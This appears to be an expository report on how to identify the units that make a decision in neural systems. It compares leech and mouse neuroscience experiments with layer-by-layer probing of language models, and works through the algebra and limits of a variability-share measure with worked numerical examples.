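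Researchers used a voltage-sensitive dye to image many neurons at once in one of the leech's ganglia, the clusters of nerve cells that repeat along its nerve cord. For each neuron, they determined when its activity on swimming trials first differed reliably from its activity on crawling trials. In some neurons, this difference appeared earlier than it did in the motor nerves. If the first units to correlate with the decision are the ones that make it, these neurons were the natural candidates.

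The researchers then injected current into individual early neurons to see whether the choice would change. None of those they tested changed it.

The researchers also looked for early signals across the whole population. They used principal component analysis to reduce the recordings to a few patterns of joint activity. They then used a linear discriminant, which is closely related to a linear probe, to find the combination of patterns that best separated swimming from crawling. This combination distinguished the two behaviours earlier than any single neuron did. Among the neurons they selected for contributing to this combination, cell 208 did influence the choice. Suppressing it during the shock made swimming more likely, and exciting it made crawling more likely.

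The early neurons that had no effect may have been side branches like S, or they may have received the decision from elsewhere. The difference between swimming and crawling could have arisen in any of the leech's 21 ganglia or in the brain at either end of its body. Even within the imaged ganglion, most cells were out of view. *A double-sided microscope to realize whole-ganglion imaging of membrane potential* reports that such studies had captured fewer than half of a ganglion's 400 or so neurons, and describes an instrument that can image the cell bodies on both sides. It also reports that the earlier dye lagged behind the true voltage. That lag would make neurons appear later than the motor nerves, so it cannot explain why some appeared earlier.

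Stimulating one or two neurons at a time could also have missed real contributions. If 20 neurons contributed equal and independent noise to a decision, pushing one of them up by two of its own standard deviations would raise the frequency of one outcome from 50 to about 67 percent. The expected shift would reach two standard errors only after about 60 trials with the push and 60 without it. Influential neurons may also be so rare that a small sample misses them. If one early neuron in 20 could swing the decision, a random sample of 30 would include none of them about 21 percent of the time. The experiment is good evidence against the view that most early neurons can swing the decision by themselves, but it doesn't rule out many small contributions or a few large ones.

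The order in which neurons discriminate is also an unreliable guide to the order in which the signal reaches them. Suppose that two neurons begin to reflect the choice at the same moment, but the difference in activity between choices grows by 10 standard deviations of noise per second in one neuron and by 40 in the other. If a difference of 2 standard deviations is needed for detection, the weaker signal is detected after 200 milliseconds and the stronger one after 50, even though both began together. Pooling neurons averages out some of their noise, so a population can also discriminate earlier than its members without receiving the signal any earlier.

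The success with cell 208 is only weak evidence that the population analysis can find the units that make the decision, because the selected neurons could have included one influential neuron by chance. The evidence that cell 208 affects the decision comes from stimulating it, regardless of which method drew attention to it.

### The layer at which a language model's answer appears

When a language model processes a token (a word or part of a word), the signal passes through its layers in order, and each layer adds to a running set of activity values. Researchers can apply a decoder after each layer to see where the model's eventual answer becomes readable.

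A common decoder is the logit lens, which applies the model's output stage directly to an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. In *The Hard Decision Layer*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) used it on four models answering multiple-choice questions. At each layer, they ranked the four option letters and averaged the rank of the letter the model finally chose. The "hard decision layer" is the one at which this average improves most. Like the emergence measure, this method uses rises between neighbouring units, but it credits only the largest rise. The results on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, were as follows.

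| Model | Hard decision layer | Accuracy before it | Accuracy after it | Accuracy at the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 26% | 87% | 86% |
| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 45% | 68% | 76% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 24% | 63% | 80% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 30% | 56% | 72% |

The layer was nearly always the same for a given model, whichever of four question sets it answered. In the two models that Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal trained further on such questions, the layer stayed the same in all but one comparison. They conclude that the model commits to its answer there. This fits Qwen well, but Llama's accuracy still rises by 17 points in the later layers. When the options had roman numerals instead of letters, Qwen's accuracy was 57 percent after layer 25 and 77 percent at the end, so the later layers must still have changed the answer on many questions.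 The location of the largest rise also depends on the scale. In the ten-unit chain, it is at unit 1 if we measure correlation and at unit 10 if we measure mutual information. Average rank is a third scale, and we have no particular reason to prefer it to the others.

A different decoder also shows a sudden change. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four models 2,256 factual questions, such as which country a person is a citizen of. For each answer and each layer, Rana averaged the model's activity over the questions that had received that answer, then checked how often its activity on a new question was closest to the average for the answer it gave. In Llama-3.1-8B, this happened for 32 percent of questions at layer 14 and 71 percent at layer 15. The other models had similar jumps, between 62 and 71 percent of the way through the network. The jump was much smaller when the answer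 was a sport, the only kind of answer that was not a name.

Rana also changed the activity in cases where a model had answered wrongly, shifting it by the difference between the average for the wrong answer and the average for the right one. Before the jump, this corrected at most 1 percent of the errors. Near the end of the network it corrected 83 to 97 percent, compared with 2 to 4 percent for random shifts of the same size. The jump therefore coincides with a real change in how the activity affects the answer. But the recordings came from the last token of the question, and the answer may have formed at earlier tokens and only reached the last one at the jump. Rana suggests this as a reason why earlier shifts fail, since the arriving answer would overwrite them, but has not tested it. If this is right, the layer where the jump occurs could be passing on the answer rather than forming it.

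The rise in these curves also has a different cause from the rise in the ten-unit chain. In the chain, information about the decision increases because later units add noise that helps determine the outcome. The layers of a language model normally add no noise. If the model always gives its most probable reply, the complete input already determines the answer, and processing cannot add to the mutual information between them. The curves rise because a limited decoder can extract more of that information from later layers. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information relative to what an observer can compute, and shows that computation can create information in this sense.

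Suppose that a decision is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on, and that all four combinations of inputs are equally common. The inputs together determine the decision, so they carry one bit about it. But a decoder that estimates the probability of outcome 1 from a weighted sum of the inputs can do no better than always output 50 percent, so it extracts no information. The same kind of decoder can extract the full bit from a later unit that compares the two inputs. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) measures the extracted information as the initial uncertainty about the decision minus the decoder's remaining error in bits. A layer-by-layer curve of this measure can reveal that the comparing unit does some of the computation, although in the terms of Koulakov and colleagues that unit is a noiseless relay.

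The layer at which an answer appears depends on the decoder. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compares the logit lens with the tuned lens, which learns a separate correction for each layer, on about 200,000 tokens in a 12-layer model. After the seventh layer, the logit lens recovered the correct next token in 11 percent of cases and the tuned lens in 19 percent. The logit lens reached 19 percent two layers later, and the two lenses agreed only at the last layer. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) warns against trusting the logit lens in early layers because it interprets them with an output stage meant for the final layer. An answer that seems to emerge at some layer may have been present earlier in a form that the decoder could not read.

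The choice of questions matters too. *Reasoning Theater (2026)* trained probes on DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. On a broad set of exam questions, the final answer became readable rather abruptly at about layer 20. On harder science questions it became readable much more gradually, which the paper takes as a sign of more genuine computation. But the probes used on the science questions had been trained on the exam questions, so part of the difference may come from how well they transferred.

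When a model reasons in writing, each word it produces becomes part of its next input, so a probe may pick up the next word instead of the decision. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) separated the two in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, using puzzles with several candidate answers. They applied two probes to the activity of Qwen3.5-4B just before it mentioned a wrong candidate on its way to the right answer. One probe identified the upcoming candidate 97 percent of the time, while the other identified the final answer 22 percent of the time, where chance was 19 percent. The candidate became readable between layers 16 and 20, but the final answer stayed close to chance at every layer tested. The final answer was readable in 86 percent of cases one token before the model wrote its conclusion, but in only 18 percent sixteen tokens before.

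A layer-by-layer curve measured one token before the conclusion would have shown the answer emerging clearly, but much of that signal could have been preparation to write a word. Han and colleagues found the opposite pattern in another setting. In Qwen3-8B, reasoning about general exam questions, a probe that took in everything written so far decoded the final answer much better than the next candidate. The model, task and probe all differed, so the cause of the difference in results is unknown.

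The leech experiment has a close parallel in multiple-choice questions. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that a probe could identify the winning option as soon as two small models had read the last option, several tokens before they had to answer. The researchers then tested this early signal by activation patching, which replaces activity in one run with activity from another. Replacing the part that the probe reads had almost no effect on the answer when done at this early point, but a strong effect when done at the last token before the answer. The probe had detected the winning option's position in the list early on, while the letter that the model had to write became readable only near the end.

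As in the leech, the activity around an early signal can matter even when the signal itself has no effect. When Wong and colleagues replaced the full activity at the ends of the option lines and matched the options by content, they restored between 70 and 102 percent of the original preference for the answer. The models did use what they had stored while reading the options, but the early summary of the winner was not enough to control the answer.

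Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found activity much like the side branch S in a vision model trained to count objects. The model divides an image into patches and gives its answer from a separate summary token. In the middle layers, patches containing an object carried little information about the total count, but replacing their activity could change the model's answer from one object to two. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from a single such patch with more than 90 percent accuracy, but replacing the activity of these patches no longer changed the answer. A search for the layer where the count becomes readable in these patches would therefore have led to a layer where they no longer affected the answer.

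## A unit's share of the decision's variability

The emergence measure depends on knowing which unit comes first, and in a loop no unit does. Koulakov and colleagues therefore offer another definition, which ignores the order of the units and follows each one's own noise to the output. A unit's variability share is the fraction of the output's variance that began as noise in that unit:

$$s_i = \frac{g_i^2\,\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2\,\sigma_j^2}$$

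Here $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of unit $i$'s own noise and $g_i$ is the gain from unit $i$ to the output. The denominator is the sum of the numerator's product over all units, so the shares add up to 1.

A unit can have a large share because it is noisy or because later connections amplify what it sends. If one unit of the ten-unit chain has a noise variance of 4 and the others have a variance of 1, that unit has a share of 4/13, or 31 percent, and each of the others has about 8 percent. A unit has a share of zero if it has no noise of its own, however strong its connections, or if it has no route to the output. The noisy side branch S, which had a credit of −0.25 under the emergence measure, correctly has a share of zero.

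Koulakov and colleagues write the numerator as a derivative:

$$g_i^2\,\sigma_i^2 = \sigma_i^2\,\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{Var}(y)}{\partial \sigma_i^2}$$

where $y$ is the output before the threshold turns it into a decision. The derivative is the rise in output variance for each unit of variance added to the noise of unit $i$. They also define a "topological" contribution, which is the derivative alone and therefore depends only on the connections. In the chain with one noisier unit, all ten topological contributions are equal, which shows that the noisy unit owes its larger share to its noise and not to its position.

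### Why it agrees with the emergence measure in a chain

Suppose that the connection from unit $i-1$ to unit $i$ has strength $c$. Two facts follow. The variance of unit $i$ is what it receives plus what it adds, and anything that unit $i-1$ sends to the output must pass through unit $i$:

$$\mathrm{Var}(x_i) = c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_{i-1}) + \sigma_i^2, \qquad g_{i-1} = c\,g_i$$

The emergence measure takes the difference between neighbouring values of $F$, which in a chain is the squared correlation with the final activity, $g_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_i)/\mathrm{Var}(x_N)$. Substituting both facts gives

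$$F(I_i) - F(I_{i-1}) = \frac{g_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_i) - g_i^2c^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_{i-1})}{\mathrm{Var}(x_N)} = \frac{g_i^2\,\sigma_i^2}{\mathrm{Var}(x_N)}$$

and this is the variability share, because in a chain the final variance is the sum of all the terms $g_j^2\sigma_j^2$.

The step that requires the units to form a chain is $g_{i-1} = c\,g_i$. It fails when unit U feeds A and B, which both feed C, because U has a gain of 2 while A and B each have a gain of 1. In this network, the emergence measure gave C a credit of −0.6. The variability shares are 0.8 for U, 0.2 for C, and zero for A and B, which add no noise.

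The published version, *How to find decision makers in neural networks*, keeps both definitions and the result that they agree wherever they can be compared. The journal later printed a three-page erratum, so anyone taking formulas from the published version should also consult the erratum. This report uses the preprint's equations, which readers can check using the algebra beside them.

### Networks with any wiring

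In a network with loops, noise from one moment can reach the output several times, so a single number no longer describes a unit's gain. Koulakov and colleagues deal with this by letting the network run in time steps:

$$x(t+1) = C\,x(t) + \eta(t), \qquad y(t) = v^{\mathsf T}x(t)$$

The vector $x(t)$ lists the activity of all units at step $t$, and $\eta(t)$ lists their new noise. The matrix entry $C_{ij}$ is the strength of the connection from unit $j$ to unit $i$. The readout $v$ lists how strongly each unit drives the output directly, and the decision is the sign of $y$ at the moment of choice.

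To find the gain, follow a single burst of noise of size 1 that enters at unit $i$. The vector $e_i$, which has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, describes the network's response to the burst when it enters. One step later the connections have spread the response to $Ce_i$, and after $k$ steps it is $C^ke_i$. Its effect on the output at that point is $v^{\mathsf T}C^ke_i$. Bursts from different steps are independent, so their variances add, and the squared gain is the sum of the squared effects:

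$$g_i^2 = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\left(v^{\mathsf T}C^{k}e_i\right)^2$$

Koulakov and colleagues reach the same quantity through $X$, the matrix of covariances between units at the same moment. Once the network has settled, these covariances no longer change from step to step. The covariances that the connections carry over, plus those of the new noise, must then equal the old ones:

$$X = C\,X\,C^{\mathsf T} + N$$

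where $N$ is a matrix with the units' noise variances on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Inserting the right-hand side into itself again and again gives

$$X = N + CNC^{\mathsf T} + C^2N(C^{\mathsf T})^2 + \dots$$

The output variance is $v^{\mathsf T}Xv$. Since $N$ is diagonal, the term with $C^k$ contributes $\sigma_i^2(v^{\mathsf T}C^ke_i)^2$ for each unit $i$, and summing over $k$ gives the unit's total contribution, $g_i^2\sigma_i^2$. The sum is finite if every burst of noise eventually dies away.

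A computer can solve the covariance equation directly, as $n^2$ linear equations for a network of $n$ units. Its mirror image, $W = C^{\mathsf T}WC + vv^{\mathsf T}$, is more convenient because the diagonal of $W$ contains every unit's squared gain.

In the ten-unit chain, each burst of noise reaches the output once. It takes nine steps to arrive from unit 1 and one step from unit 9, but every squared gain is 1, so each unit's share of the decision's variability is still a tenth.

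#### Two paths to the output

Koulakov and colleagues describe a network of six units with equal noise and connections of strength 1, in which one unit reaches the output by two paths and the others have a gain of 1. The two copies of that unit's noise arrive together and add, so its contribution to the output is twice as large as any other unit's and has four times the variance. Its share of the output's variance is 4/9, or 44 percent, and each of the other five has 1/9, or 11 percent.

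The variance is 4 only if the copies arrive at the same time. If one path took a step longer, the decision would depend on two different bursts from the unit, and their variances would add to 2.

Having many inputs does not raise a unit's share of the variability. If an output unit collects the signals of twenty others, and all 21 units are equally noisy, its share is 1/21, even though its activity matches the decision on every trial.

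#### A unit that feeds itself

Suppose that unit 1 feeds back to itself with strength $a$ and drives unit 2, whose activity is the output. Both units have the same noise. A burst in unit 2 affects the output once, with size 1. A burst in unit 1 reaches the output after one step with size 1, then with size $a$, then $a^2$, and so on. Unit 1's squared gain is therefore

$$g_1^2 = 1 + a^2 + a^4 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-a^2}$$

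and its share is $g_1^2/(g_1^2+1) = 1/(2-a^2)$.

| Strength of the self-connection | 0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared gain of unit 1 | 1 | 1.33 | 5.26 | 50.3 |
| Share of unit 1 | 50% | 57% | 84% | 98% |
| Share of unit 2 | 50% | 43% | 16% | 2% |

The noise in unit 1 is no larger than before, but the loop retains it, so the decision depends on noise from many earlier steps as well as the latest one. At a loop strength of exactly 1, the noise never decays, so the variance grows for as long as the network runs and the covariance equation has no solution. Koulakov and colleagues take the limit as the strength approaches 1, where all of the decision's variability is attributed to the loop.

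When A and B send input to each other, the credits no longer depend on where the count starts. If the output is B's activity, A and B have equal noise, and both connections have strength 0.9, then B's share is 55 percent and A's is 45 percent. Both shares approach 50 percent as the strength approaches 1.

Larger networks have many overlapping loops, so the counterpart of $a$ is the rate at which a pattern of activity across the units fades while keeping its shape. Koulakov and colleagues show that the most slowly fading patterns contribute most to the output variance. They argue that this justifies principal component analysis, the method the leech researchers used to find patterns of joint activity. When connections are equally strong in both directions, a unit contributes only through patterns that include both it and the output.

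### What an experimenter would have to know

Calculating the shares requires knowing the connections, the readout and each unit's own noise. An experimenter can record a unit's activity, but not how much of its variation came from other units.

Koulakov and colleagues separate the two with the autocovariance, the covariance between a unit's activity at one moment and its activity a short time later. They use a version of the model in which time runs continuously. Input from other units then changes a unit's activity smoothly, while its own noise pushes it in a new random direction at every instant. As a result, the autocovariance has a sharp peak at a delay of zero, and the change in slope at the peak equals the strength of the unit's own noise. For a single unit whose activity decays at rate $\lambda$, the autocovariance at delay $\tau$ is

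$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda|\tau|}$$

The slope is $\sigma^2/2$ just before the peak and $-\sigma^2/2$ just after it. The difference is $\sigma^2$, regardless of the rate of decay.

This requires recording much faster than the network changes. It does not work in the ten-unit chain, where activity moves in discrete steps and there are no very short delays to compare. It also requires white noise, whose value at one moment is independent of its value at every other, because noise that drifts smoothly would leave no peak to measure.

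If every unit is recorded at once, the connections need not be known in advance. Koulakov and colleagues suggest finding them from the equation for same-time covariances, but for three units this gives only six independent conditions for nine unknown connection strengths. The order of events provides the missing information. In the version with time steps, the covariances between all units at one step and all units at the next form the matrix $CX$, and multiplying this by the inverse of $X$ gives $C$. No experimenter has such complete recordings of an animal's brain, and Koulakov and colleagues themselves consider both calculations useless in practice. They turn to stimulation because it requires neither knowledge of the wiring nor simultaneous recordings.

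### Steady and random current

One way to estimate a unit's share is to inject a steady current into it and measure the shift in the frequency of one outcome. The shift can be positive or negative, depending on whether the unit excites or inhibits the output, so Koulakov and colleagues square it and multiply by the unit's own noise variance. This gives the correct shares in chains and trees.

It can fail in other networks. Suppose that the output receives a unit's activity from one step ago minus its activity from two steps ago:

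$$y(t) = x(t-1) - x(t-2)$$

A constant current into the unit raises both terms equally, so the output does not change. From this test alone, the unit would seem to have no influence. But if the unit has independent noise of variance 1 at each step, the two terms contain different noise values, and the output has a variance of 2.

Injecting a steady current into a unit measures the sum of its effects on the output at all delays, and the experimenter then squares that sum. The variability that the unit's noise adds to the output depends instead on the sum of the squared effects. The two are equal if the unit affects the output at only one delay. In a loop, the steady-current estimate can be too high or too low, as the example of unit 1 shows.

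| Arrangement | Effects at successive steps | Square of the summed effects (steady current) | Sum of the squared effects (noise) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single path | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cancelling paths | 1, −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Self-connection of 0.9 | 1, 0.9, 0.81, … | 100 | 5.3 |
| Self-connection of −0.9 | 1, −0.9, 0.81, … | 0.28 | 5.3 |

Unit 1's true share is 84 percent with a self-connection of either 0.9 or −0.9. Steady current would give it a share of 99 percent at 0.9 and 22 percent at −0.9.

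Koulakov and colleagues propose injecting unit $i$ with a current that varies at random from moment to moment, with an average of zero. If the current's variance is $r^2$, it adds $r^2g_i^2$ to the variance of the output, whatever the wiring. The experimenter cannot observe the output before the threshold, but can observe how the added noise affects accuracy. When a stimulus favours one answer, the noise makes the animal choose the other more often.

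#### Why 84 percent correct

Let the stimulus give the output a mean of $m$, and let positive outputs be correct. If the output has a Gaussian distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the proportion of correct answers is

$$p = \Phi(z), \qquad z = \frac{m}{\sigma}$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below $z$. Differentiating with respect to the output variance gives

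$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial \sigma^2} = -\frac{z\,\varphi(z)}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \varphi(z) = \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

For a given amount of existing noise, accuracy drops most where $z\,\varphi(z)$ is largest. The derivative of this product is $\varphi(z)(1-z^2)$, which is zero at $z = 1$. Accuracy there is $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1 percent.

At 50 percent correct, extra noise doesn't change accuracy because it corrects as many answers as it spoils. Near 100 percent, the output is usually so far from the threshold that a little more noise rarely changes its sign.

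The drop in accuracy is largest at 84 percent correct but easiest to detect at about 94 percent, because measured accuracy fluctuates less from sample to sample when it is close to 100 percent. The 94 percent figure comes from maximizing $z\,\varphi(z)$ divided by the size of these fluctuations, which is proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Detecting the effect of a weak current would take about 28 percent fewer trials there than at 84 percent. Real animals also make careless errors, which would lower the best accuracy level for detection.

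In the ten-unit chain with a noise variance of 1 per unit, the decision is correct on 84 percent of trials when the input is 3.2. Injecting random current with a variance of 1 into any unit raises the output variance from 10 to 11 and lowers accuracy to 83 percent. An experimenter would need about 8,300 trials with the current and as many without it for the expected drop to reach two standard errors. A current with a variance of 10 lowers accuracy to 76 percent, so about 190 trials of each kind are enough. But its variance is ten times that of the unit's own noise, and a current that strong might change how a real neuron responds.

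Koulakov and colleagues would repeat the test on every unit and then scale the results to add up to 1. In their model this isn't strictly necessary. If $z$ and $z'$ are the values that correspond to the accuracy without and with the current, the unit's share is

$$s_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{r^2}\left[\left(\frac{z}{z'}\right)^2 - 1\right]$$

because the expression in square brackets is the added output variance as a fraction of the original variance. With the stronger current in the example, $z$ falls from 1 to 0.71, so the bracket equals 1 and the share is 1/10. The experimenter still has to know the unit's own noise variance.

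### Random stimulation in mice

The test above uses only the variance of the injected current, but an experimenter also knows the current's exact course on every trial and can compare the current before one outcome with the current before the other. In the linear model with Gaussian noise, the difference at each delay is proportional to the unit's effect on the output at that delay. The sum of the squared effects is the squared gain. In the network with cancelling paths, the current would tend to be higher one step before outcome 1 and lower two steps before it.

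Using this knowledge greatly reduces the number of trials needed. If the ten-unit chain receives no input and random current with a variance of 1 enters one unit, the current supplies 1/11 of the output variance. Its choice probability is then 0.64, and the expected difference from chance reaches two standard errors after about 70 trials. The comparison works even at 50 percent correct, where the accuracy test cannot detect anything. Because the current is chosen at random, its correlation with the choice cannot come from shared noise or feedback, whereas the choice probability of a neuron's natural activity can.

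Day-Cooney (2021), in *Perceptual Weighting of Mouse V1 Spikes Revealed by Optogenetic White Noise Stimulation*, used this approach in mice that had to release a lever when a small striped patch appeared on a screen. Light through an optic fibre activated inhibitory cells in V1, which suppressed the neurons around them. In a third to half of the trials, the light was randomly on or off in each 25-millisecond period. Day-Cooney combined 216 sessions from 10 mice and compared the light patterns from about 14,600 trials where the mouse released the lever in time to those from about 15,800 trials where it missed the patch.

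Light had its greatest effect 52 milliseconds after the patch appeared. It had no clear effect before the patch appeared or more than 120 milliseconds afterwards, although the mice typically took 350 milliseconds to respond. In separate recordings, the light took about 12 milliseconds to have its main effect on V1 activity. After allowing for such delays, Day-Cooney found that V1's influence on detection returned to zero while its neurons were still firing well above their usual rate.

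When the patch faded in over half a second instead of appearing at once, the light had its greatest effect at 145 milliseconds. The light had little effect when researchers aimed it at a part of V1 that did not represent the patch. This makes explanations such as heating of the cortex or the mouse seeing the light less likely.

These curves show how V1's gain changes over time, not its share of the variability in the mouse's choices. Day-Cooney stimulated a whole patch of cortex and did not measure how much noise originated there, so V1 could have a high gain and still supply little of that variability. This may be true of the false alarms, when mice released the lever before any visual patch had appeared. They had no clear relation to the light, and Day-Cooney concludes that they came from fluctuations in other parts of the brain.

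Measuring shares with such an experiment would require two further precautions. The first is to compare the on-off light with steady light of the same average power. On-off light has an average above zero, so it lowers accuracy by suppressing V1 overall as well as by adding variability, and the comparison would separate these effects. The second is to include sessions in which the light did not lower accuracy. Day-Cooney left these out, reasoning that the light had probably missed its target or activated too few cells. This selection would exaggerate the size of the effect, though it matters less for the timing.

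### What the measure assumes

Koulakov and colleagues assume that units respond linearly, that noise is independent across units, and that a single threshold comes at the end. Their analysis depends on each of these assumptions.

When the output is linear in the units' activities, a unit's gain doesn't depend on what the other units are doing. If the output were instead the product of two units' activities, each with a mean of zero and a variance of 1, its variance would be 1. Removing either unit's noise would leave no variance, so by the derivative each unit accounts for all of it. Scaling these values to sum to 1 gives each unit a share of one half, which doesn't show that neither unit's noise can affect the output without the other's.

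Gains in real brains depend on circumstances. In *The influence of cortical activity on perception depends on behavioral state*, researchers used light to activate about 20 neurons in mouse V1 that preferred the same stimulus. This helped the mice detect faint stimuli but made them worse at detecting stronger ones. It had a reliable effect only when the mice were more engaged in the task. The same neurons would therefore have different gains at different contrasts, so no single share would describe them.

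The connections among neurons also matter, as expected from the formula with successive powers of $C$. Bounds and Adesnik (2025), in *Network influence determines the impact of cortical ensembles on a stimulus detection*, stimulated chosen groups of neurons in mouse V1 and related a group's effect on detection to its influence on the rest of the network. A linear model can accommodate this if the influence stays constant.

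When units share noise, some of the output variance comes from the covariance between pairs of units. Suppose three units, each with a noise variance of 1, add their activities at the output, and the noises of the first two have a correlation of −0.9. Most of the noise from those two cancels, so the output variance is only 1.2. The third unit contributes 1 of this, or 83 percent, but the formula uses only each unit's own variance and assigns each unit a third. Injecting independent current into one unit at a time would not reveal this error, because no other unit's noise cancels the injected noise.

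A unit's noise can also be correlated over time. Suppose the unit's noise in the network with cancelling paths still has a variance of 1, but a correlation of 0.9 between one step and the next. Successive values are then nearly equal and largely cancel at the output, where the variance is 0.2 instead of 2. A test that injects white-noise current would therefore overstate the unit's contribution tenfold. A better test would inject current that fluctuates as slowly as the unit's noise.

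An early threshold causes the most serious error. Suppose the ten-unit chain has a threshold after unit 5, which sends +5 to unit 6 if unit 5 is positive and −5 if it is negative. All ten units have noise of variance 1. The noise in units 6 to 10 reverses the outcome on only about 1.3 percent of trials, so the first five units determine nearly every decision. But the signal leaving the threshold has a variance of 25 however noisy those five units are, so increasing their noise does not change the output variance. Their share, calculated from the derivative, is therefore zero, while units 6 to 10 get 20 percent each.

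The emergence measure does much better here. Unit 5 carries 0.90 bits of information about the decision, which gives the first five units together about 99 percent of the credit. The random-current test would also detect them if a weak input favoured one answer, because extra noise before the threshold would make the chain choose the wrong answer more often. Output variance is misleading in this case because a threshold can fix the size of the output while leaving its sign to chance.

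## Whether the source of variability makes the decision

The variability share can credit a whole decision to a unit that does nothing but add noise. Koulakov and colleagues call this paradoxical but accept it. Their reasoning amounts to three steps:

1. A unit contributes to a decision if the outcome depends on something that originates in that unit.
2. When the stimulus is the same on every trial, only the units' own noise differs between trials.
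3. The units whose noise has the most effect on the outcome therefore contribute most to the decision.

### Two questions about a decision

An outcome can depend on a unit without depending on its noise. If all ten units have a noise variance of 1, moving the threshold at the end of the chain from 0 to 3.2 reduces the share of trials with outcome 1 from 50 to 16 percent. Koulakov and colleagues treat the threshold as a mere relay, which is right only while it stays fixed. Connections also affect the outcome, since changing the sign of one reverses the effect of all the noise that enters before it. The only reason thresholds and connections get no credit is that they stay the same from trial to trial.

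Whether the source of variability makes the decision matters most when a network has learned something. In a simple example, unit A subtracts the evidence for rightward motion from the evidence for leftward motion and adds no noise. Unit B then adds noise with a variance of 1, and the network chooses left if the result is positive. When the evidence is balanced, A's output is always zero, so B's noise determines every choice and B's share of the variability is 100 percent. When the evidence favours left by 2, the network chooses left on 98 percent of trials. Removing B's noise would raise this to 100 percent, while swapping A's two inputs would lower it to 2 percent. A determines which evidence leads to which choice, yet its share of the variability is zero. Swapping A's inputs would make no difference when the evidence is balanced, which is the condition best suited to measuring noise.

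B's noise explains why the network produced this outcome on this trial, when the same stimulus could have led to the other. A's connections, together with the threshold, explain why this evidence leads to this outcome. The variability share helps only with the first explanation, but in everyday speech "decide" covers both. When two friends toss a coin to choose a restaurant, the coin explains why they ended up at one rather than the other, but their agreement explains why heads meant that restaurant.

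### Why noise might deserve the credit

Koulakov and colleagues admit that their definition is somewhat arbitrary, but give several reasons for basing it on noise. One is that variability may contain information the experimenter has not recorded. Input from another sense, a memory, an emotional state or a change in what the animal wants could all look like noise.

Suppose that an unrecorded unit H sends activity with a variance of 9 to unit 4 of the ten-unit chain. To an experimenter who does not know about H, unit 4 seems to add a variance of 10 and gets 10/19 of the credit, or 53 percent. If the experimenter also records H, then H gets 47 percent and unit 4 gets 5 percent, the same as every other unit in the chain. Koulakov and colleagues describe a case like this and suggest that their analysis could help find where signals enter from less studied parts of a network. But this means that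 a unit's "own noise" depends partly on what the experimenter has failed to record, and the apparent source of a decision may only be the first recorded unit to relay the signal. Their suggestion also undermines the assumption that only noise differs between trials with the same stimulus.

Koulakov and colleagues also point out that unpredictable behaviour can be useful. For example, randomness in a fish's escape response makes the fish harder to catch. In many laboratory tasks, however, noise does not help the animal. If a monkey misjudges the direction of moving dots because a sensory neuron happened to fire too much, the variability share counts the mistake as part of the neuron's contribution.

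Their remaining argument is that a decision discards information by reducing a rich stimulus to one of a few outcomes, and that noise makes this easier. But a threshold can discard information without any noise. If a stimulus has eight equally likely values, four negative and four positive, it carries 3 bits. A noiseless threshold at zero keeps 1 bit, the sign, and discards the other two. If noise then reverses the outcome on 10 percent of trials, the outcome carries only 0.53 bits about the sign, so the noise has destroyed some of the information that the network was supposed to keep.

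The point about unrecorded information is the most convincing of these, but it supports crediting the source of that information, which may not be the unit that appears noisy.

### A worm that does not always respond

Gordus, Pokala and colleagues (2015), in *Feedback from Network States Generates Variability in a Probabilistic Olfactory Circuit*, traced the source of variability in a real circuit of the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and a known wiring diagram. A worm searching for food sometimes reverses and sets off in a new direction. An attractive smell makes reversals less likely, but the worm does not always respond, even when the smell is a thousand times stronger than the weakest it can detect.

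The main route from smell to reversal starts at a pair of sensory neurons called AWC. It continues through two types of interneuron, AIB and RIM, to AVA, a type of neuron that controls backward movement. The researchers kept worms still in a small chamber and measured calcium in these cells, which rises when they are active. AWC responded to the odour immediately and reliably, so the variability had to arise later in the route.

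AIB, RIM and AVA each switched between a high and a low state, spending little time in between. A state could last from a few seconds to several minutes. The three types usually switched together, and only three of the eight possible combinations lasted longer than 10 seconds: all high, all low, or AIB alone high. *Olfactory combinatorial coding supports risk–reward decision-making in Caenorhabditis elegans* reports similar spontaneous switches in these and several other neurons, typically three or four in a 12-minute recording.

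If all three types were high when the odour arrived, usually either all of them went low or none did. AIB often showed a small, quick dip even when it did not switch fully, which suggests that the odour signal had reached it but had not changed the state of the group. If AIB alone was high, the odour always switched it to low, and did so faster than when all three were high.

Activity in RIM and AVA therefore seemed to be keeping AIB from responding. To test this, the researchers gave RIM and AVA a channel from fruit flies that silences a neuron when histamine is present. With both silent, AIB responded quickly and reliably. Silencing either one alone also helped, and silencing RIM had the stronger effect. The researchers then used tetanus toxin to block RIM's chemical synapses while sparing its direct electrical connections. More than 80 percent of the neurons switched off rapidly when the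 odour arrived. Freely moving worms with the same block also responded to the smell more reliably.

The variability may not originate in RIM, because a noiseless relay could produce the same result. Suppose that an odour adds 1 to an output and that a unit R adds whatever it receives from another unit, whose noise has a variance of 1. The output is positive on 84 percent of trials. Cutting R's connection makes it positive on every trial, although R has no noise of its own and a share of zero. RIM could be a relay of this kind, since it exchanges signals with both AIB and AVA, and stimulating AVA with light raised activity in all three. Gordus and colleagues do not know what determines how long a high or low state lasts. Random events in the cells might, or chaos might, in which a system without any noise amplifies tiny differences in its starting conditions.

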